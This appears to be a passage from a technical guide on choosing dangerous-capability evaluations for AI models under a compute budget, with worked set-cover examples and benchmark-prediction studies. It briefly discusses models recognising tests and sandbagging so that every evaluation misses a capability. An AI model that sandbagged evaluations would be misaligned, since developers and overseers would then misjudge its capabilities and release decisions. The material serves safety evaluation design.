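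A full selection uses at least 205 units of the budget. Six of the evaluations (B, D, E, F, G and H) are each the only test of some pathway, so every full selection must include them. Together they cover every pathway, so A and C are redundant. The evaluator can find this out by pruning the greedy selection, which means removing any evaluation if the others test all of its pathways.

The Washington course gives a family of cases in which pruning would not improve a greedy selection. One has 62 pathways and seven evaluations that all take the same amount of compute or time. Five of the evaluations test 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 pathways, with no overlap. The other two split each of those five groups evenly between them, so each tests 31 pathways and together they test all 62. Greedy selection starts with the evaluation that tests 32. Each of the two broad evaluations would then add 15 new pathways,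 but the next of the five would add 16, and the same thing happens at every step. The evaluator ends up with all five when the two broad ones would have been enough, and pruning removes none of the five because none is redundant.

There is a limit to how badly this can go. Chvátal (1979), in *A Greedy Heuristic for the Set-Covering Problem*, proved that the ratio of the greedy cost to the lowest possible cost grows at most logarithmically with *d*, the largest number of pathways that any one evaluation tests. More exactly, the greedy cost is at most *H*(*d*) times the lowest possible cost, where *H*(*d*) is a harmonic number:

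*H*(*d*) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*d*

The proof divides the budget used by each greedily chosen evaluation equally among the pathways it newly covers. Take any evaluation in the optimal selection, which covers every pathway using the least budget, and suppose it uses *c* units of budget and tests *d* pathways. When greedy selection covers the first of those pathways, it could have chosen this evaluation at *c*/*d* units per pathway, so that pathway's share is at most *c*/*d*. When it covers the next one, this evaluation could still have covered the remaining *d* − 1, so the share is at most *c*/(*d* − 1), and so on. The *d* shares add up to at most *c* × *H*(*d*). Summing these amounts over every evaluation in the optimal selection gives the bound.

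In the example, *d* is 2, so the bound is 1.5 × 205 = 307.5. This bound is useless because the total for all eight evaluations is only 217. Guarantees like this one describe the worst possible case and give little information about a particular small table.

*A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* (Feige, 1998) showed that, with *n* pathways, no fast algorithm can always come within (1 − ε) ln *n* times the lowest cost, for any fixed ε above zero, unless a huge class of problems thought to be hard can be solved almost efficiently. Greedy selection's guarantee is a harmonic number, which is close to ln *n*, so it roughly matches this limit.

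### Choosing a fixed number of evaluations

Suppose the budget is fixed and every evaluation uses the same amount of it, so the evaluator can run exactly *k* evaluations. Greedy selection repeatedly adds the evaluation that most increases the covered weight, until it has chosen *k*. *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions* (Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher, 1978) proves that the chosen set always covers at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the weight covered by the best possible set of *k* evaluations.

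The guarantee depends on the measure of value being submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns. If *f*(*S*) is the value of a selection, *A* is a smaller selection contained in a larger one *B*, and *e* is an evaluation that is in neither, then

*f*(*A* ∪ {*e*}) − *f*(*A*) ≥ *f*(*B* ∪ {*e*}) − *f*(*B*)

Coverage meets this condition because each pathway counts only once. The vulnerability tasks add a weight of 3 to an empty selection, but nothing to one that already contains the simulated network. Coverage also meets the requirement that the value never fall when the evaluator adds a test.

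Feige's paper includes a short proof for coverage, which works the same way for any measure with these properties. Let *R* be the gap between the best possible value and the value of the current selection. Adding all *k* evaluations of the best selection at once would close the gap. Because returns diminish, the gains from adding each of them separately must sum to at least *R*, so at least one of them must gain *R*/*k* or more. Greedy selection adds the evaluation with the largest gain, which is at least as good. Each step therefore leaves at most (1 − 1/*k*) of the gap, and after *k* steps

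remaining gap ≤ (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* × best value ≤ (1/*e*) × best value

For small *k* the guarantee is a little stronger than 63%. With three picks it is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, and with ten it is about 65%.

Feige also proved that no fast method can guarantee more than 1 − 1/*e* of the best value in every case, unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. This limit comes from cases constructed to be hard, which can be very large. For a given number of picks, an evaluator can get a better guarantee by using more computation. Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978), in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, analysed a method that tries every starting set of *q* items and completes each one greedily. By their formula, for five picks, plain greedy selection guarantees 67% of the best value, trying every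 single starting item guarantees 75%, and trying every starting pair guarantees 82%. They proved that no method using comparable computation can guarantee more.

*New Performance Guarantees for the Greedy Maximization of Submodular Set Functions* (Laitila and Moilanen, 2015) gives a better guarantee for greedy selections that include at least half of the available items. An evaluator with a short list, such as ten tests and enough money for six, would be in this position.

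### When evaluations differ in cost

Ranking dangerous-capability evaluations by gain per unit of compute or time can fail badly, even with only two evaluations, although it is a sensible way to account for their different requirements. Suppose the budget is 80 units and only evaluations A and B are available. A covers a weight of 3 and uses 2 units, a gain of 1.5 per unit. B covers a weight of 8 and uses 80 units, a gain of 0.1 per unit. The evaluator picks A first, which leaves 78 units, too few to run B. The selection covers a weight of 3, although B alone would have covered 8.

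Greedy selection can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best value. Suppose a small evaluation uses 1 unit of the budget and covers a weight of 2, while a large one uses the entire budget of *M* units and covers a weight of *M*. Greedy selection takes the small one because it covers more weight per unit of budget, which leaves too little for the large one. It gets 2 out of a possible *M*, or 0.2% of the best value when the budget is 1,000.

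The usual fix is to compare the greedy selection with the best single evaluation that fits the budget and keep whichever has the higher value. This finds the best answer in both of these cases. Khuller, Moss and Naor (1999) proved in *The budgeted maximum coverage problem* that this method always achieves at least 31.6% of the best possible value. They also stated a stronger bound of 39.3%, but their proof had a gap, and other researchers proved the bound only about two decades later. Baliga, Xie and Byju (2026), in *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization*, put the exact guarantee at about 42.9%, with a proof that relies partly on computer calculations.

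In their worst cases, the best selection contains two large items, each using about 46% of the budget, and one small one. Many other items use little of the budget, and each duplicates a small part of what the best selection covers, with slightly more coverage per unit of budget. Greedy selection picks these items first, which reduces the value the large ones would still add, and continues until neither large item fits in the remaining budget.

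This can't happen when every evaluation uses only a small share of the budget. If none uses more than 10%, greedy selection alone gets at least 59% of the best possible value, and if none uses more than 25%, it gets at least 53%. Question sets and small agent tasks usually stay within these limits, but an uplift trial may not. In the example, B would use 80% of a budget of 100, and D would use 40%.

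When the best-value evaluation does not fit in the remaining budget, the evaluator should skip it and consider the next one, because a smaller one may still fit. Baliga and colleagues show that stopping at that point instead reduces the guarantee from 42.9% to 35.8%. If the worst case is a concern, they recommend Greedy+Max, which guarantees 50%. At each stage of the greedy selection, the evaluator finds the single evaluation that fits in the remaining budget and would add most to the set so far. The evaluator then keeps the best combination found across all stages.

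A more thorough method restores the full 63%. Sviridenko's *A note on maximizing a submodular set function* (2004) adapts an approach that Khuller and colleagues used for coverage. The method tries every starting set of up to three items that fits the budget, completes each one greedily and keeps the best result. Kulik, Schwartz and Shachnai proved in *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy* (2021) that starting sets of up to two items are enough. With eight evaluations there are 37 such sets, including the empty one, so an evaluator could check them all in a spreadsheet.

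### The example at a budget of 100

With a budget of 100, greedy selection by weight per unit of cost goes as follows:

| Step | Evaluation added | Weight gained | Cost | Weight per unit of cost | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: biology questions | 3 | 2 | 1.50 | 2 |
| 2 | C: vulnerability tasks | 3 | 10 | 0.30 | 12 |
| 3 | F: replication | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | 32 |
| 4 | H: sabotage | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | 52 |
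| 5 | E: AI research tasks | 4 | 30 | 0.13 | 82 |
| 6 | G: manipulation trial | 2 | 15 | 0.13 | 97 |

F and H tie, as do E and G, but the order in which they are picked doesn't change the final selection. That selection uses 97 units of the budget and covers six of the eight pathways, with a combined weight of 20 out of 30 (67%). An evaluator who followed the procedure correctly would still miss the two most important pathways, novice laboratory uplift and end-to-end network attack, which are the only ones with a weight of 5.

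The best selection is A, D, F, G and H. It also uses 97 of the budget but covers a weight of 21, or 70%. Compared with the greedy selection, it replaces C and E with D, the simulated network. D uses 40 of the budget, the same as C and E together, but contributes a weight of 8 instead of 7.

Greedy selection misses this because of step 2. At the start, D adds a weight of 0.20 per unit of budget, the same as F and H. Once C has covered vulnerability discovery, D would add only the network attack, so its weight per unit falls to 0.125, just below E and G. After the evaluator adds those two, only 3 units remain. The same problem is more severe in the worst cases of Baliga and colleagues, where evaluations that use little of the budget partly duplicate one that uses a lot, making the larger one look like a poor use of the budget.

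Comparing the result with the best single evaluation does not help here, because none covers a weight of more than 8. Greedy+Max also gives 20. Trying different starting points does find the best selection. If the evaluator starts with D and continues greedily, the next additions are A, F and H, which bring the cost to 82. E does not fit in the remaining 18 units, but G does, and adding it brings the weight to 21. Stopping when E did not fit would have left the weight at 19.

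### Finding the best selection exactly

Eight evaluations have only 256 possible selections, and a computer can check them all instantly. Thirty have about a billion, which is still manageable, but forty have about a trillion. For a few dozen evaluations, integer programming normally finds the best selection without checking each one. The evaluator sets *x_j* to 1 if evaluation *j* is in the selection and 0 if it isn't, and *y_i* to 1 if the selection covers pathway *i*. With weights *w_i*, costs *c_j* and budget *B*, the problem is to

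maximise Σ_*i* *w_i* *y_i*

subject to Σ_*j* *c_j* *x_j* ≤ *B*

and *y_i* ≤ Σ_{*j* tests *i*} *x_j* for every pathway *i*

Under the last condition, a pathway counts as covered only if the selection includes at least one evaluation that tests it. Free and commercial solvers accept problems in this form.

Branch and bound is a common way to solve such problems. *Maximizing Submodular Set Functions* (Nemhauser and Wolsey, 1981) uses it for submodular problems in general. The solver divides the possible selections into groups and calculates an upper limit on the weight of the selections in each group. It discards a group if this limit is no higher than the weight of a selection it has already found. The example is small enough to solve by hand, starting from the greedy selection's weight of 20.

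The evaluator can first consider the 128 selections that include B. The trial covers a weight of 8 and leaves 20 units of the budget. Spending the first 10 on C would add the most weight, 3. Nothing else adds more than 0.20 per unit, so the last 10 units could add at most 2, even if the evaluator could run fractions of an evaluation. No selection with B can therefore cover more than 13, and the evaluator can discard all 128.

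Next are the selections that include neither B nor D. The other six evaluations together use 97 units of the budget, so the best of these selections includes all six and covers 20, which is the greedy result.

Only the selections with D but not B remain. D covers a weight of 8 and leaves 60 units. A, F and H add a weight of 11 and use 42 units, and the last 18 units can add at most 0.133 each, or 2.4 in total. The upper limit is therefore 21.4, and because all the weights are whole numbers, none of these selections can cover more than 21. A, D, F, G and H cover 21, so no selection can do better.

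### Why the inputs matter more than the algorithm

The exact method improves on greedy selection by one unit of weight, but small changes to the table can have as much effect. Suppose a reviewer points out that a model could cross the simulated network using a known flaw, so the evaluator removes D's mark for vulnerability discovery. D then covers a weight of 5 instead of 8, the best selection with D covers only 19, and the greedy selection becomes the best available.

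The same thing happens if the simulated network uses 44 units of the budget instead of 40. The previous best selection then needs 101 units, one over budget, and the best selection within budget is again the greedy one. If the evaluator instead lowers the weight of the network attack from 5 to 4, the two selections tie at 20. Few evaluators could justify a weight of 5 over 4, or know how much of the budget a simulated network will use to within 10% before running it.

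Smola (2026) notes in *Submodular Benchmark Selection* that when benchmarks are chosen by how well their scores predict one another, the mathematical guarantees apply to the objective calculated from estimated correlations, not to the accuracy of the predictions. Similarly, a selection with 100% of the best possible coverage is best only according to the table. The choice also involves the kind of normative judgement that Mougan and colleagues describe, which no solver can make.

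An evaluator with a few dozen tests should use an exact solver, because it takes almost no compute and removes one source of error. Rerunning it with different weights, costs and marks is also worthwhile. In the example, A, F, G and H remain selected under all three changes above, but small changes are enough to replace D with C and E. Any further work on the table should therefore focus on checking the entries for C, D and E.

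### Adding requirements

The basic problem treats all weight as interchangeable, so covering two pathways with a weight of 2 each is as good as covering one with a weight of 4. Evaluators often have obligations or preferences that don't fit this assumption. Integer programming can include many of them as constraints, and solving the problem with and without a constraint shows how much it reduces the total weight covered.

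#### Mandatory pathways

The evaluator can make pathway *i* mandatory by requiring *y_i* = 1. A developer that must assess manipulation under the EU's code could do this for the manipulation row. At a budget of 100, this requirement does not reduce the best coverage, because the best selection already includes G. Making AI research automation mandatory reduces the best coverage from 21 to 20, and the greedy selection is then the best available.

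Laboratory uplift takes much more of the budget. If it is mandatory, the evaluator must run B, which leaves 20 units. These are best spent on either F or H, for a total weight of 12. Requiring the uplift trial therefore means giving up 9 units of weight elsewhere.

An evaluator might want to make both pathways with a weight of 5 mandatory. Only B tests laboratory uplift and only D tests the network attack. Running both requires 120 and the budget is 100, so no selection meets the requirement.

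The evaluator should report this result to whoever set the budget, because it means the organisation can't test both of the pathways it considers most important, whichever evaluations it chooses. The organisation could raise the budget to at least 120, or look for a test of one of the two pathways that uses less of the budget. It could also rely on an uplift trial of an earlier model, if there is a good argument that the result still applies. Otherwise, it must accept that one of these pathways will go untested and account for that in its release decision. If the evaluator relaxed the requirement until the solver returned an answer, and didn't tell anyone, the organisation wouldn't know it had this decision to make.

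#### Two tests per pathway

Gekker and colleagues recommended overlap between tests. To get it, an evaluator can count a pathway as covered only if at least two of the selected evaluations test it. This problem is called set multicover, and *Set Cover / Wolsey’s generalization*, a page of online notes on algorithms, explains that the classical analysis of greedy set cover extends to it.

In the example, only biology knowledge and vulnerability discovery have two tests. The other six pathways have one each, so the evaluator can't test every pathway twice on any budget unless someone builds more tests.

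Requiring two tests only for vulnerability discovery is feasible. C and D together use 50 units of the budget, and the best additions are A, F and H. This selection uses 92 units and covers a weight of 19, which is 2 less than the best unrestricted selection. The second test is worth that loss only if the two tests are likely to fail for different reasons, which a solver can't determine. Two vulnerability tests with the same scaffolding, task format and number of attempts may meet the requirement even though the second adds very little.

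#### The worst-covered category

High total coverage can hide a neglected category, such as loss of control in the benchmark questions that Prandi and colleagues labelled.

To prevent this, the evaluator can calculate coverage separately for each risk category and maximise the lowest figure. An integer program needs one extra variable *t* for this. The solver maximises *t* while keeping coverage in every category at or above *t*.

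Suppose the evaluator groups the eight pathways into biology, cyber, manipulation and loss of control, with the last consisting of AI research automation, replication and sabotage. The two selections then compare as follows:

| Risk category | Greedy selection | Best total coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Cyber | 37.5% | 100% |
| Manipulation | 100% | 100% |
| Loss of control | 100% | 67% |
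| **Lowest** | **37.5%** | **37.5%** |

No selection within the budget has a higher minimum. Raising biology above 37.5% would require the uplift trial, and the remaining 20 units would be too few to run tests in all three of the other categories. Since the two selections tie, the evaluator needs a second criterion, and total coverage is a natural one. The solver first finds the highest minimum, then picks the selection that covers the most weight among those that achieve it.

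Maximising the minimum treats every category as equally important, even though loss of control has a total weight of 12 and manipulation has 2. It also lacks diminishing returns. Adding a cyber test to an empty selection leaves the minimum at zero, but adding it to one that already covers the other three categories raises the minimum. The guarantees for greedy selection therefore do not apply, which is another reason to use an exact solver.

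### Allowing for tests that miss

So far, a pathway has counted as fully covered if any selected evaluation tests it. Real evaluations sometimes miss capabilities that a model has. Let *p_ij* be the probability that evaluation *j* reveals the dangerous capability on pathway *i*, supposing that the model has it. If each evaluation misses independently of the others, then the graded coverage of a selection *S* is

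Σ_*i* *w_i* × (1 − Π_{*j* ∈ *S*} (1 − *p_ij*))

The product is the probability that every selected test misses, so the expression in brackets is the probability that at least one succeeds. A second test of the same pathway now adds some value, though less than the first. Returns still diminish, so the guarantees for greedy selection still hold.

The weak point is the assumption that evaluations miss independently. Suppose two evaluations of the same pathway each have a 0.7 chance of detecting the capability. If their misses are independent, both miss with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the chance that at least one detects it is 0.91. If their misses have the same cause, they miss together, and adding the second evaluation leaves the chance at 0.70.

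Two tests can easily miss the same capability if both use the same weak scaffolding, or if the model recognises both as tests and sandbags. A tight budget can also cause shared misses. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* points out that tests with a single person in a single session may underrepresent what an organised group could achieve, and that participants with too little time may never reach their full working speed. If the evaluator saves money by cutting every trial to one short session, all the trials will tend to miss the same capabilities.

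Adding more tests with the same weakness does not remove the risk that they all miss the capability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a shared cause, such as sandbagging, makes every test miss, and that otherwise each test independently has an 87.5% chance of detecting the capability. One test then succeeds 70% of the time (0.8 × 0.875), two together succeed 79% of the time, and no number of them can exceed 80%. If all the failures were assumed to be independent, ten such tests would appear practically certain to find the capability. A single test designed to avoid the shared cause, such as one that uses a version of the model fine-tuned to do the task, could be worth more than the other nine.

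Some evidence suggests that public benchmarks overlap heavily. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) estimates that twelve well-known benchmarks measure only about five independent dimensions of ability among the stronger models. Adding questions to these benchmarks would reduce random error but would not reveal abilities that none of them measures. This is only indirect evidence about dangerous-capability evaluations, because the twelve benchmarks are general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Evaluations with strongly correlated scores might still miss dangerous capabilities for different reasons.

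The independence assumption can also change which test looks better to add next. Suppose that every mark in the example stands for a detection probability of 0.7, and the evaluator has already selected A and D. Under independence, adding C as a second test of vulnerability discovery gains 3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.63 units of weight and uses 10 units of budget, a gain of 0.063 per unit of budget. Adding the uplift trial gains 3.5 for laboratory uplift and 0.63 as a second test of biology knowledge, or 0.052 per unit of budget. C therefore seems the better choice, even though the uplift trial is the only test of laboratory uplift. If the misses have a shared cause, C gains nothing and the uplift trial still gains 0.044 per unit of budget.

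Evaluators will rarely have good estimates of how far misses overlap, but they can calculate the value for both independent and fully shared misses. For fully shared misses, they replace the expression in brackets with the highest *p_ij* among the selected tests, so that only the best test for each pathway counts. This has the same form as the facility-location objective that Smola recommends for benchmarks, and it also has diminishing returns. The true value usually lies between the two figures, but it can be higher than the independent one if one test is especially good at catching what another misses.

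In the example, with every detection probability at 0.7 and a budget of 100, the best selection is A, D, F, G and H at both extremes, so the evaluator can choose it without knowing whether the tests share misses. If the best selection had differed between the extremes, it would have been safer to assume shared misses until someone had checked why the tests fail.

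## Dropping evaluations whose results others predict

So far, a pathway has counted as covered only if the evaluator tests it directly. Under a looser definition, it is also covered if the evaluator can predict the test's score from other scores, which makes running the test redundant. If every past model that did well on vulnerability tasks also did well on tasks in a simulated network, running both evaluations on the next model may add little information beyond running one. General benchmarks overlap a great deal in this way, so dropping redundant ones can save a lot of compute or time. This method is much harder to apply to dangerous capabilities, because evaluators have few past scores to learn from, and the models they most need to understand are the ones least like earlier models.

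### Predicting a score from other scores

In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola starts with a matrix of scores with one row for each past model and one column for each benchmark. The method converts each score into standard deviations above or below the column's average, then estimates the correlation between every pair of columns. If two benchmarks have a correlation of *r*, the best linear prediction of a model's standardised score on one is *r* times its standardised score on the other.

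Suppose past models averaged 50% on a set of vulnerability tasks, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and 20% on attempts at a simulated network, with a standard deviation of 8 points. The correlation between the two scores is 0.9. A new model scores 65% on the tasks, which is 1.5 standard deviations above average, so its predicted network score is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35 standard deviations above average, or about 31%. The correlation leaves 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is √0.19 × 8, or about 3.5 points. If the developer's capability threshold corresponded to 60% on the network, the evaluator might reasonably skip the network evaluation.

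With several selected benchmarks, the prediction is a linear regression with coefficients taken from the correlation matrix *R*. If *S* is the selected set and *U* the rest, then

*ẑ_U* = *R_US* *R_SS*⁻¹ *z_S*

where *z_S* holds the new model's standardised scores on the selected benchmarks and *ẑ_U* the predictions for the others. To judge the predictions, Smola holds back some models whose scores are known and calculates

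*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared standardised scores)

An *R*² of 1 means the predictions are perfect. Zero means they are no better than guessing the past average every time, and a negative value means they are worse.

### Choosing the tests that predict the rest

The evaluator wants the selection with the highest *R*², but cannot know it before running the new model. Smola therefore uses the value that would follow if the estimated correlations were exactly right. For each benchmark *j*, let *R*²(*j* | *S*) be the share of its variance that a regression on the selected benchmarks explains. The explained variance of a selection is the sum over all *N* benchmarks:

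EV(*S*) = Σ_*j* *R*²(*j* | *S*)

Each of the *k* selected benchmarks contributes 1 to the explained variance, EV(*S*), because its score is known. The expected *R*² on the others is therefore (EV(*S*) − *k*) / (*N* − *k*), where *N* is the total number of benchmarks. If two of ten benchmarks are selected and the explained variance is 8.4, the expected *R*² is 6.4/8 = 0.8.

Explained variance does not have diminishing returns, because a test can explain more variance when added to a larger selection than to a smaller one. Suppose one hacking test measures a mixture of coding skill and security knowledge, and three others measure mostly security knowledge. A pure coding test alone predicts those three poorly. But an evaluator who has also run the hacking test can use the coding score to subtract the coding skill from the hacking score and isolate the security knowledge. The usual guarantee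 for greedy selection therefore fails, although when Smola checked sets of three, greedy selection still reached at least 97.7% of the best possible value on average.

Facility location, the objective that Smola recommends, is simpler. It credits each benchmark with its correlation *r_ij* to its single best proxy in the selection, and counts negative correlations as zero:

FL(*S*) = Σ_*j* max_{*i* ∈ *S*} max(*r_ij*, 0)

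Predicting each evaluation from its best selected proxy has diminishing returns, since a new proxy helps only where it beats the best one already selected. It also makes selections easy to check by hand. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the method chose the same five subjects every time. Professional psychology was the best proxy for 27 of the others, a miscellaneous category for 21 and elementary mathematics for 4. The method added the last two, college mathematics and abstract algebra, because the first three predicted them worst, though neither was the best proxy for any other subject.

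### Why entropy and mutual information choose worse

Engineers who place sensors have long used two other objectives, entropy and mutual information. Entropy measures the joint uncertainty of the selected scores, so an evaluator who maximises it keeps adding the benchmark that the current selection predicts worst. Mutual information measures how much knowing the selected scores reduces uncertainty about the unselected ones, so an evaluator who maximises it starts with the benchmark that all the others together predict best.

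Smola illustrates the difference with a small suite. It contains three nearly identical chemistry tests, two tests that correlate weakly with them, a slightly noisy average of those two, and an outlier that correlates with nothing. Explained variance and facility location both select a chemistry test, which stands in for the other two, and then the average, which stands in for both of its parts. Entropy selects a chemistry test and then the outlier, which doesn't help predict any other test. Mutual information selects the average first, but it selects a second chemistry test third.

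The same thing happened with real scores. In a table pooled from nine leaderboards, the first pick under mutual information was usually the overall score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark. The other benchmarks explained 95% of its variance, according to the estimated correlations, but it predicted them poorly when used alone. Its *R*² was 0.170, compared with 0.533 for MMLU's astronomy subject.

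Smola recommended mutual information in an earlier version of his paper because it beat entropy when only a few benchmarks were selected. But all benchmarks tie at the first step of entropy selection, so rounding errors had determined which one was picked. With a sensible tie-break the advantage disappeared, and Smola withdrew the recommendation.

The outlier is a poor choice for predicting the average benchmark, but it may still matter for evaluating risk because no other test can predict its result. Smola's objectives count all benchmarks equally, so leaving out one outlier among fifty lowers the total by at most about 2%, even if that outlier is the only laboratory trial. Multiplying each benchmark's term by an importance weight would help, because leaving out an outlier on a heavily weighted pathway would then lower the total by more. Facility location would still have diminishing returns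 with these weights.

### Results with many past scores

Smola compared the methods on 11 matrices of public scores. For each matrix, Smola randomly divided the models into ten groups five times and held out each group in turn, which gave 50 splits. In each split, Smola used the other nine groups to calculate correlations and select evaluations, then tested how well the selected evaluations predicted the held-out models' scores. Using the same splits for every method made small differences between methods easier to distinguish from chance.

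The table gives the average *R*² for each of the four main matrices when five benchmarks are selected. MTEB tests models that turn text into numerical representations, the pooled matrix combines nine leaderboards, and BenchPress collects scores from papers and developers' reports.

| Matrix | Models × benchmarks | Cells filled | Facility location | Explained variance | Mutual information | Entropy | Random selection |
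|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5,452 × 57 | 100% | 0.919 | 0.920 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| MTEB | 263 × 56 | 77% | 0.767 | 0.790 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
| Pooled | 118 × 114 | 31% | 0.614 | 0.593 | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| BenchPress | 83 × 49 | 34% | 0.053 | −0.085 | −0.059 | −0.300 | 0.120 |

Across all 11 matrices and selections of three, five or ten benchmarks, facility location was never significantly worse than entropy, mutual information or random selection. It was significantly better than each of them in about half of the comparisons. Explained variance sometimes did significantly better than facility location, but by at most 0.005. Random selection also did well on MMLU, where two underlying dimensions account for 90% of the variation in scores and almost any five subjects capture both.

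Careful selection matters most when the budget is very small. MMLU has 14,042 questions, and its subjects contain between 100 and 1,534 each, so a budget of 1% allows 140 questions and therefore only one subject. When facility location accounted for the number of questions in each subject, the subject it chose predicted the rest with an *R*² of 0.836. When the evaluator instead took the first subject that fit the budget from a list ordered without regard to size, the *R*² was 0.373, well below the 0.707 for a random choice.

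These savings assume that only questions use up the budget. Smola also tried counting the set-up for each subject as equivalent to 173 questions, the number in the median subject, and then nothing fitted the 1% budget. Dangerous-capability evaluations with closed networks or human participants take much more setting up than a quiz, so the second calculation fits them better.

### When the correlations are unreliable

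On BenchPress, no method was significantly better than choosing at random. The estimated correlations implied that choosing five benchmarks by explained variance would achieve an *R*² of 0.756. The actual value was −0.085, worse than predicting the past average for every model. An evaluator who looked only at the calculation would have had no reason to expect such a poor result.

The exact size of the failure depends on the method used to estimate the correlations. When Smola switched to a simpler method that uses only the models with scores on both benchmarks, the realised figure rose to 0.301. Facility location and random selection also improved, but facility location was still not significantly better than random selection. Missing scores on the held-out models explain only about 0.19 of the 0.84 gap between expectation and result. Most of the rest comes from errors in the estimated correlations,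 because too few models have scores on the same benchmarks.

With only a tenth of the models for training, facility location's *R*² on the pooled matrix also fell, from 0.614 to 0.137, about the same as random selection. Its *R*² on MMLU barely changed, because a tenth of the 5,452 models still left more than 500 for training.

No published study seems to have applied these methods to a matrix of dangerous-capability scores, so any conclusion about such scores is an inference. The matrix would probably resemble the one in BenchPress, or a sparser one. BenchPress has 83 models, while a developer may have run its current cyber evaluations on only a dozen. Most results are private, so evaluators cannot easily pool them. Scores from different years may also reflect different scaffolding, or a test that the developer has since made harder.

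The gaps in such a table are unlikely to be random either, because developers tend to run the expensive tests on the models that worry them most. Smola's method for filling gaps assumes that scores are missing at random. For the most dangerous capabilities, every past model may have failed the test. The test's scores would then all be zero, with no variance and no defined correlation with other tests. No regression on those scores could predict the first model to succeed, which is the one the evaluator needs to detect.

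An evaluator can check a prediction by hiding a past model's known score, predicting it from the other scores and comparing the two. The hidden score should come from the most capable past model, because it is the closest match to the next release. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026), the paper behind BenchPress, estimates how reliable each prediction is. It considers whether errors come from sparse scores, a lack of closely related benchmarks or scores that are intrinsically hard to interpolate, and combines such signals with the disagreement between several predictors.

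### Groups of tests left out of the calculation

Smola also tested leaving out a whole group of related benchmarks, such as one type of task. The evaluator estimates correlations among the remaining benchmarks, chooses five of them, and uses those five to predict the missing group. On MTEB and the pooled matrix, the chosen five predicted the missing group no better than five picked at random from the remaining benchmarks. They did significantly better than random picks on two of the six matrices tested, by at most 0.025, and both of those matrices consist largely of MMLU subjects.

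"No better than random" here means that optimising the selection for some groups gave no special advantage in predicting the missing one. An evaluator who selects tests to represent biology and cyber therefore has little reason to expect them to represent sabotage too. Random selections still predicted the missing group on MTEB with an *R*² of 0.676, because the tasks have a lot in common. Selecting tests to predict that group as well raised the figure to 0.707, but this requires past scores on the group, so someone must have run those tests on earlier models.

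Wang approaches the same problem through stereology, the study of what flat slices reveal about a solid object. Each benchmark is a slice through a model's abilities, and many slices in nearly the same direction leave most of the shape unknown. To count the independent directions, Wang uses the eigenvalues *λ_i* of the correlation matrix for *k* benchmarks:

effective dimensions = *k*² / Σ_*i* *λ_i*²

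If the benchmarks are uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1 and the result is *k*. If they are perfectly correlated, one eigenvalue is *k*, the rest are zero, and the result is 1.

Wang estimates that twelve general benchmarks have about five dimensions among the better-scoring half of the models, but only about 2.1 across all models. Much of the apparent redundancy comes from comparing weak models with strong ones, since a weak model does badly on everything. An evaluator who includes many old, weak models in the matrix will therefore overestimate the redundancy among the models that need testing.

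Wang's greedy selection needs seven of the twelve benchmarks to cover 90% of the directions that the full twelve measure. When Wang randomly split the twelve into halves 500 times, the halves disagreed about the best model in 92% of trials. A subset can evidently predict other results well on average and still be a poor guide to which model is best. Wang, an independent researcher, expects that the linear approximation behind the theory would probably fit safety benchmarks less well.

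### Models that surpass their predecessors

Prediction also gets worse when new models are stronger than the ones used to compute the correlations. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, measured this for questions within a benchmark. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. Each method estimated a new model's score on the full benchmark from its results on only 50 questions. The simplest method averaged the results on 50 randomly chosen questions.

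In one experiment, the old and new models came at random from the same pool. Plain random sampling of questions had an average error of 4.8 percentage points. The best method drew 10,000 random sets of questions, fitted a regression to each and kept the most accurate, which reduced the error by 42%. Fitting a regression to a single random set reduced the error by 37%, so most of the benefit came from the regression.

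In the other experiment, the old models were the weakest half and the new ones the top 30%. The method that had done best now had an average error of 12.8 points, compared with 4.6 for plain sampling, and it did worse than plain sampling on all 19 benchmarks. Its error was about 185% higher on average across the benchmarks. The regression had learned which questions separated weak models from each other, which was a poor guide to strong ones.

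Augmented inverse propensity weighting still beat plain sampling on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. It predicts the model's result on every question from the old models' results, then uses the model's actual answers to correct for systematic error in those predictions, so a bad regression adds little error. Its advantage among stronger models was only about 13%. Doubling the random sample to 100 questions reduced the error from 4.6 to 3.1 points, which no method achieved with 50. Evaluators testing an unusually capable model should therefore ask more questions if their budget allows.

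Smola's more encouraging results for whole benchmarks depend on which average is used to calculate *R*². With five benchmarks chosen using older models, facility location predicted later models' scores with an *R*² between 0.72 and 0.74 on three datasets. This *R*² measures errors against the old models' average, so if all the new models score far higher, a method can score well by predicting the general rise, even if it cannot tell the new models apart. Measured against the new models' own average, *R*² fell from 0.72 to 0.37 on one of the three datasets. It fell from 0.64 to −0.96 on data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, where models released from January 2025 scored far above earlier ones. Knowing that the next model will probably be better at everything is of little use to someone who must decide which threshold it has reached.

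### Keeping the rare failures

A subset of tasks can reproduce average scores and still lose the results that matter for safety. Jiang, Yuan and Li (2026), in *MemRiskBench*, studied this with 120 scripted episodes in which an AI agent must use stored information correctly over many turns. There are 24 episodes for each of five kinds of failure:

- relying on outdated information
- resolving conflicting information wrongly
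- leaking one user's information to another
- reusing information that a user has withdrawn
- breaking an earlier instruction

These tests measure behaviour, not dangerous capability. The study also covered only five models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, all run in compressed form on a local computer.

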